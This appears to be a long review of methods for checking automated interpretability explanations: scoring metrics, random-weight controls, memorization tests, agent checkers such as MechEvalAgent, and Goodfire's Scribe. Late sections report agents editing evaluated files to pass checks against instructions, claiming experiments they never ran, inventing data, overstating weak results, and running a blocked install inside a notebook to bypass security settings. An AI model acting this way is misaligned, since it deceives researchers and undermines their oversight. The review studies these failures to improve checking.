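An explanation of what activates a component implies a prediction for every possible input. Researchers can use detection and fuzzing scores to test these predictions for millions of components, without already knowing the correct explanations.

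Much depends on how the score treats mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that activates on pets. They test four explanations of it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
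| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. If a neuron activates for every picture of a pet and no others, only overlap scores "pet" above both "animal" and "dog", because recall also gives "animal" a perfect score and precision also gives "dog" one.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests of the scores themselves. In one, they randomly deleted half the labels of a neuron's correct concept to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the other, they added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. Of the 18 scores they tried, five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

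Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on activating and non-activating inputs, fell noticeably for only 54% of neurons when the concept became too broad. This failure also affects detection, because detection accuracy on equal numbers of activating and random texts is the same measure. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 texts in a million, and an explanation fits those 1,000 plus 1,000 others. Half of its positive predictions are wrong, so F1 is 0.67. But it is wrong about only 0.1% of the inactive texts, so balanced accuracy is 99.95%.

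The choice of inputs matters as much as the scoring formula. For neurons with a known function, correlation was the best score at identifying the right explanation, as long as the inputs were a fair sample. It failed the test for overly broad concepts when half of the inputs were top activations and half were random, the mixture OpenAI used in 2023. For rare features, a judge would have to read thousands of texts in a fair sample to see a handful of activations. Close negatives expose an overly broad explanation with less reading.

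Tests that use only inputs written from the explanation have the opposite bias, because they never show what else activates the component. Researchers should calculate any score on inputs that the agent did not see while forming its explanation.

The simulation score is also a poor guide to which high-scoring explanations are best. Among the 300 that Huang and colleagues audited, the correlation between the score and F1 on new sentences was −0.1. The narrow range of scores would have weakened any correlation, but picking the top-scoring explanations from this group would still not have selected better ones.

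### What a good prediction leaves open

An explanation can predict activations well even if the component does nothing useful. The clearest evidence comes from untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers of a similar size, trained SAEs on the randomized models, and had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the fuzzing scores of the randomized and trained versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where every token got a new random representation each time it appeared. In smaller models, the trained version outscored the randomized one more clearly.

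The explanations of the random networks' features could still be true. A random network turns the same word into the same numbers, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it. Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while the trained networks' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, a difference the average score did not reflect.

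Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They froze its encoder or decoder at random values, or let each feature's direction move only slightly from a random starting point. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

These SAEs could still learn a lot while keeping their directions close to a random start. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its start, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 to some meaningful direction. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the model used, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs in general.

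Both studies suggest also running the whole procedure on a randomised version and reporting the difference. Researchers also have to intervene on a component to find out whether the model uses it. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses.

### Comparing with a known answer

If researchers built a component to do a particular job, they can compare an explanation of it with what it does. FIND does this for functions and AgenticInterpBench for circuits. Such tests can reveal mistakes that would barely lower a prediction score, such as claiming that a head attends more to the letter "x" when it attends to all letters equally.

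Tests on artificial data can also show that a popular measure of an SAE's success, the share of variance its reconstruction explains, is misleading. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with some features much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the SAEs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth found 43%. On real activations, where the true features are unknown, 71% might have looked like a reasonable result.

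An agent that succeeds on an artificial system with a known answer may not succeed on a real model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, ranked first for component descriptions on AgenticInterpBench but last on the arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. Tests with known answers are therefore best for finding out what kinds of mistakes an agent makes, and less useful for estimating how often it will make them on a real model.

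### Comparing with published findings

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six published circuit studies, which concern real models and have answers that experts have already worked out. The agent did about as well as a one-shot baseline, but when they looked closely at the disagreements, they found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

Sometimes the published answer was doubtful. An earlier study of Pythia-160M labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original label came from a single task, so the head may behave more regularly there. But an agent that reported the irregularity would lose points.

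The same problem appeared in a larger group of heads. LLaMA-7B can answer questions about which object is in which box, and an earlier study reported that 40 "value fetcher" heads attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested each head on 500 examples. In 28 of the 40, the right object received the most attention less than half the time, and in head 14.13 it did so 2% of the time. When they applied the logit lens to head 24.5, the top token was one of the wrong objects in 66% of cases.

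These figures don't prove that the label is wrong for all 28 heads. With several objects in each prompt, a head that picks the right one 40% of the time may still be helping, and a large group of heads can together do a task that none of them does reliably alone. The patching results were also mostly compatible with the label, since replacing any one head's output raised the probability of the right answer in at most 18% of cases. But the 40 heads given this label differ a lot, and an agent that described each one accurately would often give an answer that doesn't match the label.

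Matching the published answer is also poor evidence that an agent did good research. Haklay and colleagues' agent tested its hypotheses on new prompts, which the one-shot baseline could not do, but the comparison with published answers did not count this. Such a comparison also does not penalise an agent that skips the experiments, as Claude Code sometimes did on AgenticInterpBench.

### Recall and guessing

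An agent may also have memorized the published answer. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both of their systems, the name of the indirect object identification circuit and one example sentence. Without running experiments or searching the web, it listed all 16 heads in five of the published classes and their roles. Its only two errors were extra heads in the class that detects repeated names. GPT-5, the judge, recalled less and misattributed the work to Anthropic.

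This wasn't apparent from the results. Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary, although the one-shot system once used the phrase "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes, but an imperfect score isn't evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers.

Even a model that hasn't read the paper may guess well. Claude said it did not know the circuit for objects in boxes, but its outline of how such a circuit would have to work broadly agreed with the published one. The models in these studies perform simple tasks, which can be done in only a limited number of sensible ways.

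*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes an agent that reanalyses the data behind published claims. It also uses a screen for contamination that would transfer easily to interpretability research. In a separate test, the agent receives the reference and the claim but no data, and has to state the size of the effect. If its answer is within 0.05 Cohen's d of the published effect, the researchers flag the study as possibly contaminated.

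Researchers can screen for prior knowledge by asking the investigating model what a component does before it can run any experiments. A correct answer may be recall or a good guess, but either way, a later match with the known role is weak evidence that the experiments revealed it. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model may fail to recall something on request and still draw on it later.

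Researchers can also choose circuits that are unlikely to be in the model's training data. Khan and colleagues left the two indirect object identification models out of AgenticInterpBench for this reason. Their arithmetic circuit came from a paper that appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the commercial models they tested. This protection is temporary, since later models will probably be trained on the paper, and an agent with web access could look it up.

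### The noise test

Knowing the answer doesn't mean that a model relied on it. To find out whether Claude had, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results before either system saw them:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

A logit lens result, for example, is a list of token probabilities, and shuffling reassigns those probabilities to tokens at random. The system receives the real result at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Haklay and colleagues ran both systems on the indirect object circuit at α = 0 and at six values from 0.5 to 1, three times each.

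Accuracy hardly changed up to α = 0.7 and then dropped substantially for both systems. A system that was only reciting the paper would have stayed as accurate however bad the evidence became, so the drop shows that the experimental results influenced the answers.

The flat stretch could mean that Claude's memory filled in what the noise had hidden, or that the real pattern was still visible. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, and the shuffle moves that 0.9 to the token "blue". At α = 0.7, "blue" gets about 0.63 and "Mary" about 0.27. In the next prompt, the recipient's name gets about 0.27 again, but a different random token gets 0.63. Anyone who compares ten prompts can see that only the recipient's name recurs.

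Running the same test on a circuit that the model can't have memorized would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy there also held up to 0.7, the agent would be interpreting the data despite the noise. If accuracy fell much sooner, the agent would probably be relying partly on memory for the familiar circuit.

The drop above 0.7 doesn't rule out help from memory when the results are clean, either. A model could recall the list of published roles and use the experiments only to decide which one fits the head it is studying. That is much easier than working out a role from scratch, and it would also fail once the evidence was mostly noise. A more direct test would be to label one head's results with another head's number and see which head the agent describes.

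### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no published answer. Their agent groups a circuit's heads by function. If two heads in a group do have the same function, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model.

A head's weights fall into two parts. The query and key weights (KQ) determine where the head attends, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it adds to the residual stream. Haklay and colleagues swapped each part separately between two heads and compared the model's predictions before the swap, P, with those after it, Q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two are:

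JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The distance between the heads averages the square roots for the two swaps:

distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

The silhouette score then measures how well a head fits its cluster. If a is its mean distance to the other heads in its own cluster, and b is its mean distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster,

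silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 for a head that resembles only its own cluster, and negative for one that would fit better in another cluster. The score for a set of clusters is the average over all heads.

For example, suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and "John" 20%, and swapping either the OV part or the KQ part between heads A and B changes this to 70% and 30%. With base-2 logarithms, the square root of the divergence is 0.10 for each swap, so the distance between A and B is 0.10. Swapping the OV part between A and a third head, C, also gives 0.10, but swapping the KQ part changes the prediction to 30% and 70%, which gives 0.44. The distance between A and C is the average of these two values, 0.27.

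If A and B form one cluster and C is in another, A's silhouette is (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.27 = 0.63. Grouping A with C instead, and leaving B by itself, changes it to −0.63.

Haklay and colleagues measured the distances on 40 examples per task. They compared random clusters, the experts' published clusters, and those that each system produced in 15 attempts:

| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean |
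|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Recipient, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The experts' clusters scored well above random in every circuit, which supports both the measure and the experts. The agent's clusters averaged close to zero in four of the five circuits, though they were also better than random in all five. They had no clear advantage over the one-shot system, which agrees with the comparison to published roles.

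Individual attempts varied a lot, and the best sometimes beat the experts. A researcher could use the score to choose among attempts without knowing the right answer. In four of the five circuits, attempts with higher scores tended to agree better with the published clusters (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74). Pythia-160M showed no such relationship, so choosing by score there would have been no better than choosing at random.

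The measure scores how an agent groups attention heads but not how it describes the groups, which is an important gap when checking an explanation. An agent that sorted the heads perfectly but described every cluster wrongly would get full marks. The measure also covers only attention heads. Two heads that barely affect the output will look alike whatever they do, because swapping them barely changes it. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

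### Rerunning the work

None of these checks tests whether the agent ran the experiments it describes, and it may not have. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan describes an agent whose "validation" of a circuit only checked whether each component was on the list of components it had been given. Other agents claimed to have done ablation studies that did not appear in their code.

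Tan and his colleagues therefore built an agent that repeats the work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe this system, MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code. It needs the plan, the code and data, a guide to the code, and the final report. It then examines three things:

- **Coherence.** Does the code follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions? This includes checking whether the effects are large enough to matter and whether the report gives any measure of uncertainty.
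- **Reproducibility.** An agent reruns the code and then repeats the study in a new session, without access to the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of up to 5%.
- **Generalisability.** An agent tries the finding on a new model and new data, and a new method on a similar task. It gets up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

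Every check is pass or fail. Bai and colleagues ran the whole evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

MechEvalAgent was tested on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating known studies and half by exploring open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories from human researchers. Human evaluators using the same checks found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the evaluators had missed.

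One of the 51 concerned a study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms. The research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun produced 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. The higher correlation supports the circuit, but the report still misdescribed the test. The human evaluator had found nothing wrong.

In another study, the research agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported the published circuit for indirect objects. Its own output showed that the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, which means the circuit scored the wrong name higher. The agent had probably seen the right conclusion in its training data and reported it regardless of the evidence. None of the 20 agent-written studies passed the check for statistical uncertainty, compared with 60% of the human repositories.

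Human evaluators noticed some problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of how a model handles instructions in several languages, the research agent reported a support value of 0.13 for one neuron as if it were an average over the whole task. A human evaluator noticed that the value came only from the translation part.

### How far to trust these figures

Bai and colleagues report more than 80% agreement between MechEvalAgent and the human evaluators, which is less impressive than it sounds because most checks pass. Each study went through about 20 checks, for roughly 600 decisions in total. If each of the 87 faults is one failed check, an evaluator that passed everything would agree with people about 85% of the time. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 faults, which is better evidence because an evaluator that always answered "pass" would find none.

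The 51 additional faults are harder to interpret because some are clearly real, as in the acronym study, while others depend on how strict the evaluator is. MechEvalAgent often failed repetitive code that people passed, and the two agreed on that check in only 30% to 40% of studies. Counting a fault after one failed run out of three also produces more faults. When Bai and colleagues required two failed runs instead, agreement rose to 89.4%.

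The human evaluators in the comparison were only three of the paper's own authors. Just one of them examined each study, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The same authors rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but independent evaluators might have rated it lower.

Bai and colleagues tested two weaker versions to see what running the code contributed. One could read only the final report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with people fell to about 45% on average. Both rejected much more work than people did, so agreement fell because they couldn't tell sound work from unsound work and tended to reject what they couldn't confirm, not because they overlooked faults.

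Speed is the strongest practical argument for MechEvalAgent. People needed 2.2 hours per study on average, and 3.35 hours for human studies. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's study and about an hour for a human study.

A poor experiment can be perfectly reproducible, and rerunning it carefully does not make it more informative. The ablation that HYVE planned for the averaging head, for example, would be just as uninformative the second time.

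### Who checks the checker

MechEvalAgent itself made mistakes that would be serious in a human reviewer. In early trials it sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to files and tracked every change. They also observed that Claude Code was reluctant to give negative feedback and treated ambiguities in the checks as reasons to pass the work. Tan said in his talk that "we also do not know how to evaluate a MechEvalAgent".

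The question also applies to the judge models that score explanations, and there researchers have a partial answer. Khan and colleagues had two people and two judge models rate the same descriptions of 17 components. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

An evaluator that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, however often it is right. For component descriptions, kappa was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the people and the judge models, so the models agreed with the people nearly as well as the people agreed with each other. The two judge models came from different companies, and only the lower of their two scores counted, which makes it harder for a model to benefit from a judge that favors its own writing.

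A checker that runs on the same model as the agent it checks may repeat that agent's mistakes. MechEvalAgent's replication step deliberately uses the same model in a new session, which is a fair test of whether the instructions are complete but a poor test of whether the reasoning is sound.

Planting faults in sound studies would test a checker more directly. Researchers could delete an ablation from the code of some studies, change a number in the report of others, and leave the rest alone. They could then count how many of the planted faults the checker finds and how many faults it reports that don't exist. This would give both error rates without relying on three people's opinions. The test would work best for faults that researchers know how to plant, and worst for subtle errors of interpretation.

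If a second checker reviews the first, somebody still has to check the second. But a program can answer questions that need no judgement, such as whether the code runs, whether a number in the report matches the output, and whether an intervention took place. People can then focus on the remaining questions, starting with the cases where repeated evaluations disagree.

### A checklist for accepting an explanation

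These steps are roughly in order of cost, so that a bad explanation fails early:

1. Rewrite the explanation until somebody could prove it wrong. It should specify which inputs activate the component, which similar inputs don't, and what the component does to the output, if that is part of the claim. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations that Huang and colleagues studied contained the phrase "related to". Nobody can test "pizza and related food items" without first deciding whether it includes cheese.
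2. Find every experiment that the explanation relies on in the code and the raw output. If one is missing, disregard whatever depends on it.
3. If other researchers have published an answer, ask the model for it before it sees any results. If it already knows or can guess the answer, don't count a match as evidence.
4. Test the explanation on inputs that the agent hasn't seen, including weak activations and close negatives. Use a score that penalises both kinds of error, such as F1 or correlation.
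5. Give the same test to a one-shot explanation and to an explanation that belongs to another component. To claim that the model learned something, also run the procedure on a version with random weights.
6. Write down the most plausible rival explanation and run an experiment for which the two predict different results.
7. Intervene on the component and check that the output changes as predicted. Compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere in the model.
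8. Have a new session repeat the main results from the plan and the code, without the report. Do this several times and record how much the results vary.
9. Try the explanation on other data and, if it is supposed to apply more widely, on another model. Otherwise, state where it has been tested.

An explanation doesn't have to pass all nine steps to be useful. A label that only helps people search for features needs to pass at most the first five. An explanation that fails the seventh may still correctly describe what activates the component, and researchers can keep it if they drop the claim about what the component does.

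## Dividing the work between researchers and agents

There are too many explanations to put each one through a checklist like that. One layer of a model can have thousands of features, most of which no researcher will ever look up. Someone has to decide which features get only a one-shot label, which go to an agent and which go to a person.

### The cost of one layer

Parkhamchuk and Payne spent between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature on their agent. The SAE they studied covers one layer of Gemma-2-2B and has 16,384 features. Running the agent on all of them would cost

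16,384 × $0.39 ≈ $6,400 at the low end
16,384 × $1.70 ≈ $27,900 at the high end

The model has 26 layers, so covering all of it with SAEs of this size would cost between $166,000 and $724,000.

At the prices EleutherAI gave in 2024, one-shot labels for the same layer would cost about $3, and one round of detection scoring would cost about $97. A person spending ten minutes on each feature would need 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

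Running an agent on every feature looks like poor value, because this agent only tied with Delphi's one-shot labels on average. But it did find better explanations for some features that Delphi had got wrong, so the money is better spent on features whose labels are likely to be wrong.

### Sending only the doubtful labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 38% of Delphi's labels faulty. At that rate the layer has about 6,226 faulty labels, and sending exactly those to the agent would cost $2,400 to $10,600. In practice nobody knows which ones they are, so a researcher needs a screen, which will miss some faulty labels and flag some good ones. If b is the share of labels that are faulty, r the share of faulty labels that the screen flags, and f the share of good labels that it flags by mistake, then for N features

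number sent to the agent = N × (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The table compares a screen with other ways of choosing. The screen's figures, r = 80% and f = 20%, are made up but plausible.

| Plan | Sent to the agent | Cost of agent runs | Faulty labels the agent never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature | 16,384 | $6,400–$27,900 | 0 |
| Perfect screen | 6,226 | $2,400–$10,600 | 0 |
| Imperfect screen | 7,012 | $2,700–$11,900 | 1,245 |
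| Same number at random | 7,012 | $2,700–$11,900 | 3,561 |

The imperfect screen saves more than half the money and still sends four fifths of the faulty labels to the agent. Choosing labels at random costs the same but misses nearly three times as many faulty labels.

The obvious screen is a low detection score, but a single run of detection may be little better than choosing at random. As van der Ben and colleagues found, the score of an individual feature changes so much with a new draw of examples that its reliability ρ (the ICC described earlier) was only 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on another. Averaging helps. If the draws are independent, the average of k draws has a reliability of

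kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten draws would raise a reliability of 0.18 to 0.69, and one of 0.07 to 0.43. They would cost about $970 for the layer, less than the agent runs they would help to avoid. But even a perfectly reliable detection score would miss labels that describe a feature's input when the feature is really about the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of features in that output group, or roughly 2,500 in this layer. A program can flag many of these mismatched labels cheaply by listing the tokens each feature promotes and having a model check whether the label fits them.

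Another cheap signal is how concentrated a feature is, meaning the share of its total activation that falls on its single most common token. Parkhamchuk and Payne sorted features into four classes this way, intending to use a different strategy for each:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Agent's average score | Delphi's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 5 | 91.6% | 89.5% |
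| 0.2 to 0.5 | 12 | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Below 0.1 | 5 | 74.2% | 76.2% |

Concentration is a fair guide to which labels to trust, but not to where an agent would help. The agent was ahead only in the most concentrated class, where one-shot labels already do well, and that lead is weak evidence because the class has only five features. For the most diffuse features, the agent may be better used to establish that no short explanation works.

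An agent's answer shouldn't automatically replace the label. This agent sometimes made a good explanation worse, so a researcher should compare the two on texts that weren't used to produce either. It may also be worth keeping both, because Parkhamchuk and Payne noticed that their agent's wrong answers tended to be too specific, whereas Delphi's labels tended to be vague but roughly right. Someone searching the labels will still find a feature if its label is vague, but may never find it if the label is too specific.

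### Waiting until somebody needs the answer

The mixed plan still spends thousands of dollars on features that nobody may ever use. Suppose p is the chance that a label is wrong, q the chance that the agent repairs it, L the loss if somebody relies on the wrong label, and c the price of a run. The run is worth buying if

p × q × L > c

With p = 38% and a guess of 50% for q, L has to be more than about $2 for the cheapest agent runs to be worth their cost, and $9 for the most expensive. A researcher who wastes ten minutes on a mislabelled feature has probably lost about that much. So a run makes sense for almost any feature that somebody is about to study, but rarely for one that nobody will look at. If a search returns ten candidates, checking them all costs between $4 and $17.

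The one serious drawback of waiting is that the search will miss mislabelled features. Researchers who need to find these features should either search the activations as well as the labels, as InterpAgent does, or run the screen.

One good use of researchers' time is to audit a random sample of the labels that passed the screen. Checking 200 labels at ten minutes each takes 33 hours and gives the error rate to within about 7 percentage points. No automatic score can replace this audit, because researchers need it to find out whether the score works. They should also check features that somebody wants to base a safety claim on, and cases where repeated agent runs disagree.

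### Giving an agent a notebook

Labelling features is repetitive, and researchers know most of the useful tests in advance, which is less true of open-ended research. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes Scribe, an agent that the interpretability company built to design and run experiments. The company distinguishes experimenting agents, which should produce valid and informative conclusions, from the more common software agents, which should produce programs that work and are easy to maintain. Current models have been trained on far more examples of software development than of experimentation.

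Goodfire's main lesson was to give the agent a live Jupyter notebook. A notebook divides code into cells and keeps everything in memory between them, so the agent can load the model once and, if a cell fails, fix and rerun only that cell. An agent that works with ordinary scripts has to reload the model on every run, which can take several minutes, even when it has only fixed a trivial error.

A notebook keeps the activations in memory, so the agent can follow up on a result without recomputing them. It also makes the work easier to check, because the code, output and comments stay together and Scribe names each notebook with the time and a short description. Agents working with scripts tended to leave many near-identical files with names such as "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", and it was hard to tell which one had produced a given figure.

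Parkhamchuk and Payne considered giving their own agent a notebook but decided against it. They expected it to be slower, more expensive and harder to debug than a few fixed tools, and they thought the faults they were trying to repair didn't require arbitrary code. Fixed tools make sense when an agent will do the same job thousands of times, because small savings on each run matter and the tests are already known. A notebook makes sense when the agent has one open question, because the test it needs may not exist yet.

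Agents can also use a notebook to get around security settings. Goodfire saw agents try to install software from the command line, get blocked, and then realise they could run the same command inside the notebook. An agent's notebook should therefore run in an isolated environment.

### What Scribe found

In an early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe a deliberately vague task. The agent received code for loading Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA sequences), an SAE for it, and the *E. coli* genome, and Goodfire asked it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. The features it picked included feature 2812, which activates on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery. Researchers at Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature themselves and included it in their paper on Evo 2.

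A rediscovery is useful evidence because the researchers had reached the answer separately. It would be weaker evidence if the model behind Scribe had been trained on the paper, and Goodfire doesn't mention testing for that. Either way, anyone can check the finding by comparing the feature's activations with the known positions of the ribosomal RNA genes.

Scribe's knowledge of biology also helped. If a model behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, an agent immediately recognises them as the three stop codons, which mark the end of a protein's code, while a machine learning specialist might miss their significance.

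In other trials, the task was more specific. Goodfire asked Scribe to steer Flux, an image generator, by subtracting its activations for frowning faces from those for smiling faces and adding the difference to new images, and the steering worked. The agent also looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, and found a direction in the weights of a vision model that researchers could use to reduce unwanted memorisation. These are selected successes, and Goodfire does not report how many runs produced nothing useful.

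### Running several agents at once

Giving ten agents the same research question can be useful because they may try ten different approaches, whereas having them all write the same software function mostly wastes effort. Goodfire therefore built a version of Scribe that runs unsupervised, and often uses it to run several follow-ups in parallel after a promising first experiment. The company found that models propose surprisingly good follow-ups once they have seen an initial result.

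Goodfire treats agreement between the agents as replication, and says that one useful insight among many runs can justify them all. Both points need some care. Agents that run on the same model may share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate research groups. And more runs produce more false alarms. If 20 agents each test an idea that is false, and each has a 5% chance of a positive result by luck, the chance that at least one reports a success is

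1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If a researcher reads only the most exciting report from a parallel search, the result will usually be due to chance. The best result should be retested on new data before anyone believes it, and the report should include the number of runs.

### Invented data, hopeful wording and lucky bugs

Goodfire found that its agents were biased towards optimism, and describes three forms of it:

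| What the agent does | Goodfire's example | How a reader can spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Invents data | Unable to download a dataset, it draws the trend it would have expected | No cell loads the real dataset, or one creates random numbers shortly before the figure |
| Describes a negative result as positive | It calls an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal", or highlights the one input in 100 that worked | The wording is stronger than the numbers, and the report has no baseline |
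| Takes a bug for a discovery | It reports 100% accuracy without suspicion | The result is too good, and often survives when someone shuffles the labels |

Invented data is the most alarming of these but often the easiest to detect, because the agent tends to explain what it is doing. In Goodfire's example, the agent openly justified the made-up figure. But someone who reads only the report can miss the problem if the justification appears only in the transcript.

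Hopeful wording is harder to catch because the numbers may be correct. An F1 of 0.5 sounds like half of a perfect score. But if half of the test cases are positive, flipping a coin gives a precision and a recall of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.5, while answering "yes" every time gives

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The agent's "signal" would then be no better than random guessing and worse than always giving the same answer. The same score would be excellent if only one case in a thousand were positive, so someone has to add the baseline before the score can be interpreted.

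Bugs are a particular problem in interpretability because researchers hope to find surprising results. When a test reaches 100% accuracy, a common cause is that the answer leaked into the input, for example because the activations were read at a position where the model had already processed the answer. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the test can reveal some of these errors, because accuracy should fall to chance if the test is sound but may stay high if it is broken.

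### Critic agents

Goodfire uses other agents to look for these faults. A critic can review the finished experiment and list its errors and limitations, or watch the run and step in when the agent is about to take a shortcut. A researcher can also ask a second model about the session while it is running. In one such conversation, GPT-5 read the transcript of an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4 and found an error in the code.

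Reviewing at the end gives the critic all the evidence, but by then the agent may have based several more experiments on invented data. Reviewing during the run can prevent this, though the critic has only part of the evidence and may interrupt an unusual step that would have proved sound. Using a model from another company as the critic, as in the GPT-5 example, reduces the risk that it will miss the same errors as the agent.

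Goodfire gives examples of critics catching errors but no rates, so it isn't clear how many errors they miss or how often they raise false alarms. MechEvalAgent's record against human evaluators is a better guide to how well a critic works when it can rerun the code.

### Why human checking becomes the bottleneck

A software agent can keep working until its code passes a test suite, but Goodfire points out that research has no equivalent. Nobody can specify in advance when an experiment is complete, when to accept a negative result instead of trying again, or how suspicious to be of a good result. Researchers learn to make these judgments from experience, and until agents do too, a person has to make them.

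Bai and colleagues' human evaluators needed 2.2 hours per study. At that rate, if ten agents each finish one study per working day, checking the week's 50 studies takes 110 hours, enough work for nearly three full-time reviewers. Doubling the number of agents doubles the reviewing, and faster or cheaper agents don't shorten the time needed to review each study.

Goodfire calls the backlog "shallow validation debt" and considers it less harmful than the backlog in software. Unreviewed code becomes part of a program that people then can't understand or change without more help from agents, while an unreviewed experiment can sit in a folder without affecting other work.

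That is true only as long as nothing depends on it. Goodfire's habit of launching a batch of follow-ups after a successful first experiment creates this kind of dependence. If the first result came from a bug, every follow-up may be worthless. A researcher with only an hour should therefore check the first experiment before starting the follow-ups, and check those later.

Reviewing is also slower when the agent lacks context. Much of what a research group knows, such as which ideas failed and why, is in old conversations, and an agent that hasn't seen them may spend a night retrying an idea that already failed. Goodfire considers the lack of long-term memory a crucial limitation of current agents. The company expects researchers to work more like the head of a laboratory, spending more of their time writing down plans and decisions and reading other people's results.

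### When an agent reports that it found nothing

Critics and reviewers mostly examine positive claims, which helps when an agent is too optimistic. But an agent may also stop too early and report that there is no effect after trying only one or two methods that didn't find one.

An agent may find nothing because there was nothing to find or because it didn't look properly. How much a null result means depends on how likely the agent was to find the effect if it existed. Suppose an effect is as likely to exist as not. If the agent finds nothing, the chance that the effect exists anyway is 17% for a thorough agent that would find it 80% of the time, but 33% for one that gives up early and would find it only half the time. The researcher usually won't know which figure applies.

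Researchers can check how well an agent searches by planting a known effect in the same batch as its other tasks, with the same instructions, and seeing whether the agent finds it. If the agent misses the planted effect, its other null results are only weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

### A researcher rereads the neurons

The most ambitious recent claim for people and agents working together comes from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. Working with modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, the Hindustan Times reported. He had the initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 project, in which GPT-4 explained every neuron in the same model and about 1.7% were found interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

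Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures of concepts in a neuron are related meanings that grew out of each other during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Researchers had mostly attributed polysemanticity to superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. If that explanation is right, researchers can't read neurons directly and need something like an SAE to separate the concepts first.

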